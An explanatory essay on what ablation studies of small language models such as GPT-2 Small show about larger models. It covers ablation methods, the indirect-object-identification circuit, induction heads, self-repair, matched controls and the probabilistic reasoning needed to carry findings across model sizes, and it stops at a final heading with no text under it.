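# Small-model ablation studies as evidence about larger language models

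## What is an ablation study, and why run one on a small model?

In an ablation study, researchers remove or neutralise one part of a system and measure what changes. This resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer the function of a brain region from what goes wrong when it is damaged. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of how to explain neural networks, treats the two as the same kind of intervention. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the word "ablation" into computing in a 1970s tutorial on speech recognition. He pointed out that engineers can build every part of a system and still not know how much each part contributes.

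Today researchers often experiment on a small language model to draw conclusions about a much larger one. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has a trillion, roughly 8,000 times as many. Whether a fact about the small model is evidence about the large one depends partly on what the experimenter did to the small model, and "ablation" can mean two rather different experiments.

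### Two experiments with one name

In a component ablation, the researcher disables one part of a trained model, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs the model again. A training ablation involves training a model again without one ingredient, such as a dataset or a design choice, and comparing the finished models.

Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, draw this distinction for DETR, a network that finds objects in pictures. When DETR's designers trained it without its entire encoder, the stage that first processes the image, average precision fell by only 3.9 percentage points. Hütten and colleagues instead took a finished DETR and zeroed half the weights that feed the encoder's attention. Its score for locating objects fell by 39 points. The two scores measure different things, so the ratio between the drops means little. But a larger drop after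 training makes sense, because a network trained without an encoder can learn to do the work with its other parts, while a finished network has no further training in which to adjust.

People who build models routinely run training ablations. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* recounts more than a hundred from the development of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Each run should change only one thing, because otherwise nobody can tell which change made the difference. Developers run these tests because intuition can be wrong. For example, training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers seem like ideal training text. When the final model is too large to train repeatedly, developers test a choice on a small proxy model to predict how it will turn out in the large run. Kimi K2's developers ran some of their ablations on a model with 3 billion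 parameters. Ablations take considerable compute even at reduced scale. Those for SmolLM3 took 115,200 GPU hours, about two-fifths of what the main training run took.

Component ablations need no training at all. They do need some idea of what the components are.

### Inside a transformer

A GPT-style language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that could come next. Its architecture, the transformer, turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers.

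*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running list of numbers at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. The stream itself does no processing. Whatever one layer adds stays there for all later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it.

Each layer has two parts. The first is an attention layer, which in GPT-2 Small consists of 12 attention heads running in parallel, so the model has 144 heads across its 12 layers. A head moves information from earlier words to the current position. It gives every available position a weight, and it "attends to" a word when that word's position gets a large weight. The second part is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which transforms what the stream already holds at each position without moving information between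 positions.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, the raw scores for the next token. In the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary" and the likely mistake is "John". The logit difference, Mary's logit minus John's, measures how much higher the model scores the right name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small on 100,000 sentences of this type. Because probabilities grow exponentially with logits, a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

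The additive design makes it practical to ablate a single head. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so a researcher can change one term of the sum, keep the others, and run the later layers on the altered residual stream.

### What to put in the gap

The researcher still has to change that term to something. A transformer has no null value for a head, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) puts it, so every ablation writes a replacement into the gap. Three replacements are in common use. Write h(x) for the head's output on input x:

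- Zero ablation replaces h(x) with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces h(x) with the average of the head's outputs over some reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces h(x) with h(x′), the head's output on a different input x′.

Whichever the researcher picks, the effect of the ablation is

effect = score of the intact model − score of the ablated model.

Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 3.56 and ablating some head brings it down to 3.06. The effect is 0.50, or 14% of the original score. If the logit difference had risen to 4.06 instead, the effect would be −0.50, and the head would have been working against the right answer. (Researchers who measure loss, where lower is better, usually subtract the other way round.)

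Wang and colleagues avoided replacing a head's output with zero because, they argue, zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the model may rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant offset. They used mean ablation instead, taking the mean over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. A head ablated this way still signals that a name belongs in that position, but not which name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs. Researchers often want this because it leaves ordinary grammar alone, but it also means that the choice of reference set partly defines what the ablation removes.

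The choice of replacement matters a lot, according to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which separates two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried, which is what the experimenter hopes to measure. Spoofing is the damage that the replacement itself causes, by giving later layers a value that belongs to a different input or contradicts the rest of the stream. Li and Janson searched for the constant value that does the least harm. A constant carries no information about the input, so any harm beyond that minimum must come from spoofing. On GPT-2 Small with the Mary-and-John task, the minimum for the median component was 11% of the harm under zero ablation, 18% of the harm under resample ablation and 33% of the harm under mean ablation. By this measure, most of the harm found with the standard methods comes from the replacement.

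The choice of replacement matters less in some experiments than in others. *Through the Looking Glass* compares the three replacements in two experiments. When the ablation removed only the components that seemed necessary for a prediction, the results agreed to within seven percentage points. When it kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation and 3% under resampling, partly because zeroing the rest of the model also removes components that counteracted the prediction.

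### A task and its circuit

The Mary-and-John task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and it is the best-known test case in this field. Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 Small performs it from end to end. Their explanation is a circuit, a set of model components that together carry out one task, and it consists of 26 attention heads in seven classes.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) summarises the circuit's algorithm. Some heads detect that the name John has occurred twice. Their output reaches the S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject"), which write a signal into the residual stream that steers attention away from the repeated name. The name-mover heads then attend to the names in the sentence, mostly to Mary, and copy whatever they attend to into the output. The paper also finds the circuit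 in the larger GPT-2 Medium.

Researchers label heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. The name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and the S-inhibition heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Wang and colleagues used other tests besides ablation to work out these roles. To check that name movers copy names, for example, they calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that make the model less likely to predict the name they attend to.

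Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.38, though given the account above, performance should have collapsed. Other heads had taken over the copying, so this ablation alone would have wrongly suggested that the name movers hardly matter. The researchers named the eight strongest of these heads backup name movers, because they do little copying in the intact model and start doing it when the regular name movers are ablated. This is a case of self-repair, the tendency of later components to make up for part of what an ablation removed.

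The circuit is a good but incomplete explanation of how the model does the task. The model kept 87% of its logit difference when every attention head outside the circuit was ablated. However, Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers out of their analysis, and the model could not do the task when all the MLP layers after the first were ablated, even though ablating any one of them made little difference.

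### Induction heads

The other common example, the induction head, is simpler and more general. It is an attention head that completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever A and B are. For example, a language model given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" will favour "sat" as the next word, which is the kind of continuation an induction head produces.

The mechanism requires two attention heads in different layers. The first copies into each position the identity of the token before it. The second, the induction head, attends from the latest A to an earlier position where the copied token is also A. That position holds B, the token that followed A last time, and the head raises B's logit. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models, as the mechanism requires.

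Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made the definition testable. They gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice, so that only the repetition could help it predict the second half. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy and increases that token's logit. The IOI circuit contains two such heads, although there they help signal that a name has been repeated.

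Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads do far more than copy. Language models predict later words in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context, and this improvement is one meaning of "in-context learning". The researchers ran more than 50,000 head ablations across 34 models. Removing the induction heads from small models built only from attention layers eliminated almost all of the in-context learning. They had no ablations for their largest models, so they argued from correlations and individual examples.

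### Why small models

One reason to use a small model such as GPT-2 Small is that anyone can download it, and Hugging Face's *gpt2* page lists it under the permissive MIT licence. A component ablation requires changing the model's internals while it runs, which is impossible if the developer offers the model only as an online service. GPT-2 also comes in a range of sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters according to NVIDIA's *GPT-2* documentation, so an initial check in a larger version takes little extra work.

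Ablating a small model is also quick. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and ran the accompanying controls in 199 seconds on a single Apple M5 processor without a graphics card. At that speed, a researcher can repeat the whole study in a morning with more data or on another small model, which nobody does with a trillion-parameter model.

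Researchers keep studying the same few models, which makes each new result easier to interpret. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses IOI in GPT-2 Small, four years after the circuit was published, and gives practical reasons. The right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy. Researchers can vary the names, places and sentence patterns one at a time, and they can check their findings against earlier work. Scoring still needs care, because accuracy depends on how it is measured. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 Small, while Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, which counts only how often the right name scores higher than the wrong one.

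None of these reasons implies that large models work the same way. Wang and colleagues do offer a reason to think so, by analogy with biology, where close study of a few model organisms has led to discoveries that apply to other species. This relies on the hope that small and large language models are similar enough, which the ablation itself does not test.

### From a drop to a claim about larger models

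Drawing a conclusion about a large model from an ablation in GPT-2 Small takes several inferences, and each can be wrong even if the earlier ones are right.

The experiment measures how much the score drops on a given set of prompts when a particular head is ablated in a particular way. The drop alone does not establish the causal claim that the small model depends on that head for the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) points out that removing any set of components reduces the network's capacity, so some loss is expected even when the components are irrelevant. The remedy is a matched control, which applies the same ablation to the same number of randomly chosen components in the same layers. Li and Subramani match on number and type of component. They also measure the damage on held-out data, meaning examples that were not used to choose which components to study.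 Otherwise, the chosen components may look important only because of quirks in the examples used to select them.

A claim about mechanism goes further and states what the head does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that the same drop can fit several accounts of what a component does. In their example, briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after a permanent lesion, which suggests that the sudden silencing had upset other regions downstream. To decide between accounts, a researcher needs a prediction that follows from only one of them. Wang and colleagues tried this with IOI. If the model finds the answer by suppressing the repeated name, then repeating Mary's name as well should make it choose wrongly more often. When they inserted a sentence that repeated her name,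 the wrong name outscored the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence that mentioned John again had no such effect. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

The claim about a target model, the larger model that the conclusion is about, comes only after these steps. A finding transfers if it is also true of the target model. Experiments on GPT-2 Small can make transfer seem more or less likely, but they can't show it directly.

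A result in that position is preliminary evidence, which raises the probability of a claim enough to justify testing it but not to settle it. Olsson and colleagues described their own work as preliminary. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational for large ones, and said they were publishing partly so that others could establish the claim more firmly. Doing so calls for a confirmatory test, in which the researchers fix the hypothesis, the method and the criterion of success before they know the result. Such a test can change the conclusion even within one small model. In Huang's first run, five heads seemed to matter especially for one task, but this pattern faded in a larger rerun to which Huang had committed in advance.

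## What does an ablation establish about the small model itself?

An ablation can lead to a wrong conclusion about GPT-2 Small itself, for reasons unrelated to the model's size. For example, Huang's study began with a mistake in code that looked reasonable.

### Removing the wrong thing

Huang was auditing an existing program for ablating attention heads. The program set to zero 64 of the 768 numbers in an attention layer's final output at each position. This assumes that each block of 64 belongs to one of the 12 heads.

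It doesn't, because the layer mixes the heads together before it returns anything. Each head h first computes 64 numbers of its own, zₕ. The layer multiplies them by that head's block of a matrix called the output projection, Wₕ, and adds up the results:

layer output = W₀z₀ + W₁z₁ + … + W₁₁z₁₁

Each term is 768 numbers long, so every number in the total can include a contribution from every head. To ablate head 3, a program has to set z₃ to zero before the multiplication, which deletes the term W₃z₃ and leaves the other eleven unchanged. The faulty program instead deleted a twelfth of every term, so eleven-twelfths of W₃z₃ remained.

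Both versions run without errors and produce a ranking of heads. Huang compared the rankings on a copying task, in which the prompt lists four random words, then repeats the first three, and the model should continue with the fourth. Induction heads complete this kind of pattern. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Anyone who used the faulty list to look for counterparts in a larger model would have started from heads chosen more or less at random.

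Huang found the error in one program and does not estimate how common it is, but it is at least easy to catch. The corrected code runs a few tests before each experiment to check that the ablation changes only the requested head's 64 numbers and that the model's output returns to normal afterwards.

### A score with room to move

Even a correct ablation is uninformative if it cannot change the score. GPT-2 Small got none of Huang's 200 addition problems right, although the numbers to be added only went up to 20. Accuracy cannot fall below zero (a floor effect), so every head would appear to have no effect on arithmetic.

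The model had the opposite problem on the copying task, where it got 99.5% of its answers right. An ablation lowers accuracy only if it changes which word the model ranks as most probable. If an ablation cuts the probability of the right word from 90% to 55%, accuracy stays the same because the right word is still the most probable.

Scoring the log-probability of the right answer, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, avoids this problem. In the example above, the log-probability falls from −0.11 to −0.60, a loss of about half a nat (the unit for natural logarithms). It also changes when accuracy is already at zero. A drop in probability from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 lowers the score by 0.69 nats, even though the model's answer is wrong both times. GPT-2 Small averaged −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic, so both scores could fall as well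 as rise. The logit difference in the Mary-and-John task has the same advantage over accuracy.

### Compared with what?

Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts (0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0) and tested them on 100 held-out prompts. There, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats, which cuts its probability by about a third.

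To find out whether that is a lot, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model. Their average effect was 0.029 nats, and 90% of the sets fell between −0.033 and 0.113. None reached 0.412. Another 1,000 sets matched the chosen heads layer by layer. This matters because four of the five are in the first two layers, where heads might be important for almost anything. The average rose only to 0.051 nats, and no set came close to 0.412. The ranking of heads was also nearly the same on both halves of the prompts. So the five heads matter for copying in GPT-2 Small, and luck in choosing them cannot explain the result.

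The controls average the effects of ablating single heads, so they don't show what happens when all five are ablated at once. Huang also used only zero ablation, so some of the damage may come from the zeros themselves. That problem varies in size, and *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case where it was small. In the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, ablating five selected heads lowered the score on a set of school mathematics problems by 41% when zeros replaced their outputs and by 36% when averages did, while ablating five random heads lowered it by 6%. Nobody has run the same comparison for the heads Huang chose.

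The tests so far don't show whether the five heads matter for copying in particular, because a head that supports all of the model's processing would also pass them. Ablating the heads also worsened arithmetic by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds as much as it worsened copying, even though the model can't do arithmetic. Huang subtracted the effect on arithmetic from the effect on copying, which left 0.139 nats. About 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078).

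That might have been a real preference for copying, obscured by too few prompts. Huang committed in advance to a single rerun with 500 prompts per task instead of 200, and to reporting the result whatever it was. In the rerun, the overall effect on copying held up against both kinds of control. The difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats, and more than a quarter of random sets now matched it (p = 0.274). A true preference should have become clearer with more data, so much of the damage is probably general.

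The positions of the heads support the same conclusion. The induction heads in the IOI circuit are in layers 5 and 6, and none of them are among the top five, even on a task that suits them. Heads in the first two layers feed into all later layers, so zeroing one of them can disrupt a computation in a later layer.

Huang repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a compressed relative of GPT-2 with six layers and 72 heads. Most of the findings were the same. The results of the faulty and correct methods were again uncorrelated (r = 0.001, with no overlap in the top five), and the selected heads had an effect of 0.586 nats on held-out prompts, against 0.080 for random sets and 0.054 for layer-matched ones. Copying accuracy was 90.0%, further from the ceiling. But this time the preference for copying was clear, at 0.492 nats (p = 0.001), so the same protocol led to opposite conclusions about specificity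 in two small models from one family.

### When later components make up the loss

Controls protect against overinterpreting a drop, but they don't help when ablating an important head causes hardly any drop. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the model respond. On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later layers of their input.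 When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 added more to the same answer's logit. Among the middle layers, where the response was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Wang and colleagues had suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages it to develop backups. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so the effect must have another cause.

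Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, gave the effect a definition that works for single heads:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, ablating it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda ablated attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of a special task. In all of them, later layers compensated for the ablated head, but this self-repair was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, it could be near zero on one word and so large on another that the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single, simple explanation was unlikely and described two mechanisms that contribute.

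One cause of self-repair is normalization. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more, even though no other component has taken over the head's role. By one rough estimate, this could account for up to 30% of self-repair.

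The other mechanism is erasure, in which some neurons in late MLP layers subtract from whatever answer the earlier layers favour. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net gain of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula above then gives a self-repair of 0.7, although no other component has taken over the head's function. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. After one ablation in the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors on more than 16% of the words examined.

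### Backups or counterweights?

Two studies from 2026 take up the question in GPT-2 Small and describe the same heads quite differently.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat the backup name movers as spares that stay mostly idle until needed. On their prompts, ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise had kept the logit difference from falling further, they ablated the name movers again while freezing the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

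They also showed that ordinary ablation of one head at a time is a poor way to find such heads. Instead, they measured each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, and looked for an increase. Given one known backup and one other head, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of the compared methods that use only the intact model. Removing other trios of heads did similar damage but did not reveal the backups, so the backups' response depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much the model's performance drops.

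Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated one don't switch on in response. They were already counteracting it in the intact model, and the ablation merely removes what they were counteracting. The authors point out that an ordinary ablation can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares only two states, with the component and without it, so they turned the component down gradually instead.

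Their main experiment asks a model whether a statement is true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs in one detail and has the opposite answer. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons, the "core", responsible for just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then set the core to a chosen dose, λ. At λ = +1 it has its normal value. At λ = −1 it has the value it would take on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two, where it carries no information about which answer is right. Within that range, they claim, the contribution E of a later component to the right answer follows a straight line:

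E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is a fixed number that describes how it responds to the core. For one late neuron in Google's Gemma-2-9B, on true statements, own is −0.332 and γ is −0.727. This gives:

- at λ = +1, the intact model, E = −0.332 − 0.727 = −1.06
- at λ = 0, with the core's signal removed, E = −0.33
- at λ = −1, with the signal reversed, E = −0.332 + 0.727 = +0.40

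Removing the core's signal raises the neuron's contribution by 0.73. This rise follows the same line as the neuron's usual behavior, though someone running the ablation might well conclude that the neuron had started to compensate for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

Their account also offers a reason why self-repair looks so noisy. Any ablation sets the core to some value v, and v corresponds to a dose. If the core's normal value is a, its value on the partner prompt is a′, and m is the average of the two, then

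λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

Say a is 6 and a′ is 2, so m is 4. Replacing the core's output with 4 gives a dose of 0, as intended. Replacing it with zero gives −2, well past a complete reversal. Since a and a′ vary between prompts, the same ablation delivers a different dose each time. In GPT-2 Small, mean ablation landed outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for name mover 9.6 and 8% for name mover 9.9.

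The evidence for the line is fairly good. Of 81 later components in the four larger models, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes clearly different from zero. Lines fitted at three doses explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at two held-out doses, depending on the model. Components whose input weights were closely aligned with the core's output also tended to have steeper slopes, as expected if the coupling existed before the ablation.

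In GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues dosed name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the ten heads of the IOI circuit that lie in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, one of the two heads that make the name they attend to a less likely output, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. The five backup name movers among the seven had slopes between −0.018 and −0.127.

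These results only partly replace the older view that self-repair has several causes. A smooth response over five doses is evidence against an abrupt switch, but it does not show that the response is linear. Ahmad and colleagues found that a simple curve predicted the held-out doses considerably better than a straight line did, though the curve bent only slightly. Their main study covers one task, and the check on GPT-2 Small covers ten heads.

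The disagreement about the backup name movers is also partly about words. A head that normally helps a little, and helps more as the name movers weaken, also has a negative slope. The backups Gong and colleagues measured fit that description. As a group, they already added 0.57 in the intact model, and they added more with each name mover removed. Because the group was never fully idle and did not work against the right answer, "counterweight" describes head 10.7 much better than it describes these backups.

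A later study makes the claim that self-repair has one cause look even weaker. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and measured what contributed to the repair. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.32 came from suppressing heads that suppressed less after the ablation, as the counterweight account predicts. Another 0.51 came from the combined change in all the other heads and MLP layers, and most of the rest came from the division by the stream's size. Ahmad and colleagues had found that this division explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, so its share evidently depends on the model or the task.

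Gupta and colleagues also tried removing the retrieval heads' output only from the input to selected backup heads, while the rest of the model still received it. The backup heads barely changed, so they must respond mostly to changes elsewhere in the network rather than directly to the missing signal. This is compatible with a fixed slope, which can include indirect routes, but the slope then summarizes several steps rather than a single connection. The amount of repair also changes with model size, so a correction worked out in a small model may not suit a large one.

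Whichever account is right, a small drop after ablating a head is poor evidence that the head is unimportant. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit searches, because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they tend to stand out anyway. The risk is greater for components near the cut-off, which a search may wrongly include or leave out.

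### The same circuit on changed prompts

An explanation of a small model can also pass its tests because the test prompts are all alike. The original tests of the IOI circuit used sentences that name John twice and Mary once, and the circuit's supposed algorithm is to discard the repeated name and output the other. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on sentences where that algorithm should fail.

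Nainani and colleagues inserted "Mary was happy" before the second mention of John, so that both names were repeated and discarding repeated names would leave no name to choose. A longer version mentioned Mary three times, which should have made hers the name to discard. Wang and colleagues had tested the full model on similar prompts. Nainani and colleagues also tested the circuit, mean-ablating everything outside it, on 200 prompts of each type.

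| Mentions of Mary | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (original task) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model did worse on the changed prompts, though it still favored Mary. The circuit's performance barely dropped, and with three mentions it was better than on the original task. A circuit-to-model performance ratio of 2.59 is a bad sign, because a circuit that explains the model should do as well as the model and no better.

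The ablation caused this result by removing the information that makes the new prompts difficult. Some heads in the circuit detect repeated names. When Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit, only the second "John" had an important route into those heads, so the circuit includes that route and the test blocks the routes from all other words. When Mary's name is also repeated, the heads cannot detect it. They detect only the repeated "John", later heads suppress that name, and the circuit answers "Mary".

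S-inhibition head 8.6 shows the difference. In the full model, it attends about equally to the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to John as to Mary. The original prompts contain only one repeated name, so they could not have shown this.

Nainani and colleagues then worked out new circuits for the changed prompts. These used the same 26 heads as the old circuit and no others. The connections increased from 110 to 120 with two mentions of Mary and to 130 with three. The added connections let the detecting heads receive the repeated "Mary". The new circuits reached 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference, lower than on the original task but no longer above 100%.

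Changing the prompts barely altered the list of heads but undermined the account of what they do together. The model still prefers Mary when both names are repeated, so discarding repeated names can't be its whole method. Word order seems to be part of the explanation. With two mentions of each name, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when Mary came first in the sentence and 1.20 when John did. Nainani and colleagues traced this to head 2.2, which favours whichever name comes first, and left the rest of the mechanism for later work.

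### Showing that a part matters and showing what it does

Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (whether changing it changes the model's behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs). A well-controlled ablation can establish causal relevance. To establish causal role, researchers have to specify beforehand where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same.

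Huang ranks findings about a model by strength. An intervention effect that beats matched controls is stronger evidence than a correlation or the presence of some information inside the model. A contribution specific to one task is a stronger finding, and a mechanistic role is the strongest. The five heads in GPT-2 Small show an intervention effect. Huang does not claim that they compute induction, and because they failed the specificity test, the evidence could not support that conclusion.

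Head 10.7 shows why establishing what a head does takes more than an ablation. If ablating it raises the correct name's score, the head is causally relevant, but it could be raising John's score, lowering the scores of names in general, or simply adding noise. In earlier work that Gupta and colleagues build on, McDougall and colleagues proposed that the head detects whatever word the model is about to predict and lowers that word's score. Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that the head will stop singling out Mary if the name movers' signal is removed from its input. When researchers replaced that signal with a neutral value, the head attended to the two names about equally.

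## Why would a result in one model be evidence about another?

Suppose a well-controlled ablation shows that certain heads matter for a task in GPT-2 Small. The experiment tested only that model, so drawing a conclusion about a larger one requires a further premise about how the two are related. A little probability theory makes that premise explicit.

### The arithmetic

Let S be "the claim holds in the small model", L "the claim holds in the large model", and E the positive ablation result. The claim might be that the model uses induction heads to continue repeated text. If E bears on L only through S, then

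P(L|E) = P(L|S) × P(S|E) + P(L|not S) × P(not S|E)

where P(L|E) means the probability of L given E. The formula averages two cases, one in which the small-model claim is true and one in which the ablation misled the researchers, and weights each by its probability after the experiment.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Before the experiment, S has a probability of 0.3. The ablation gives a positive result 80% of the time if S is true and 20% of the time if S is false. L has a probability of 0.6 if S is true and 0.15 if it is false. Then:

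- before the ablation, P(L) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.285
- after it, P(S|E) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63
- and so P(L|E) = 0.6 × 0.63 + 0.15 × 0.37 = 0.43

The result more than doubles the probability of S but raises the probability of L by only about half. Better experiments on the small model could raise P(L) further, but even if they made S certain, P(L) would reach only 0.6, which is P(L|S). To raise it above 0.6, researchers need evidence from somewhere other than this small model.

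Rearranging the formula separates the two things that the inference depends on:

P(L|E) − P(L) = [P(L|S) − P(L|not S)] × [P(S|E) − P(S)]

In the example, P(L) rises by 0.45 × 0.33 = 0.15. The ablation affects only the second factor, the rise in P(S). The first factor, P(L|S) − P(L|not S), describes the connection between the models, and if it is zero, the ablation is no evidence about the large model. If P(L|S) were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same experiment would raise P(L) only from 0.195 to 0.24.

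A result S in a small model is evidence for a result L in a larger one only if P(L|S) is higher than P(L|not S). Large transformers very probably have heads that attend to the preceding word, whatever anyone finds in GPT-2 Small. Finding such a head there would therefore hardly change the probability, because P(L|S) and P(L|not S) are both high.

The condition that E bears on L only through S also matters. Roche and Shogenji, in *Dwindling Confirmation*, call it screening off, and they use playing cards to show how support can fail without it. Learning that a card is a heart makes it more likely to be a red jack, and a red jack is more likely than a random card to be a diamond. But a heart can't be a diamond, so the first fact rules out the last even though each fact supports the next. Roche and Shogenji prove that when screening off holds, support passes along the chain but weakens on the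 way, unless one of the propositions logically entails the next or the reverse. In the earlier ablation example, the result is four times as likely if S is true as if S is false, but only about 1.9 times as likely if L is true as if L is false.

Screening off is probably a reasonable approximation for most ablations, but it can fail if S is too crude. Suppose S says only that some heads "matter". A very large effect might then be better evidence about other models than a barely detectable one, even though both make S true. Researchers can reduce this problem by including a minimum effect size in S.

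### Where could a value for P(L|S) come from?

The most direct justification would be a track record. Drug researchers have one, because they have tested many treatments in animals and then in people. *Six decades of evidence*, a paper on why drugs fail in clinical trials, cites an industry analysis of toxicity tests. People showed a toxic effect 43% of the time when the animals had shown it, and 14% of the time when the animals hadn't. These figures correspond closely to P(L|S) and P(L|not S), although they are conditioned on the results of the animal tests, which can be wrong.

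Even high agreement rates between animal and human studies need careful interpretation. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 367 treatments for 54 diseases. It reports 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people, yet only 5% of treatments had won regulatory approval at least ten years after the first animal study. The 86% compares how often animal and human studies reported a benefit, and it covers only treatments that reached human studies. Approval is a much harder standard to meet. Approval rates also varied by field, from none of 16 treatments for mental health disorders to 3 of 15 for cancer, though these samples are small.

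Findings that a small language model has certain components, such as induction heads, could hold in larger models much more often than findings about how much damage ablating those components does. Estimating either rate would require a sample of small-model findings that researchers later tested in larger models, chosen without regard to the results. Researchers have reported some transfers and some failures, but nobody drew those cases at random. For now, an estimate of P(L|S) is mostly a judgement about how similar the two models are.

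### Is the argument circular?

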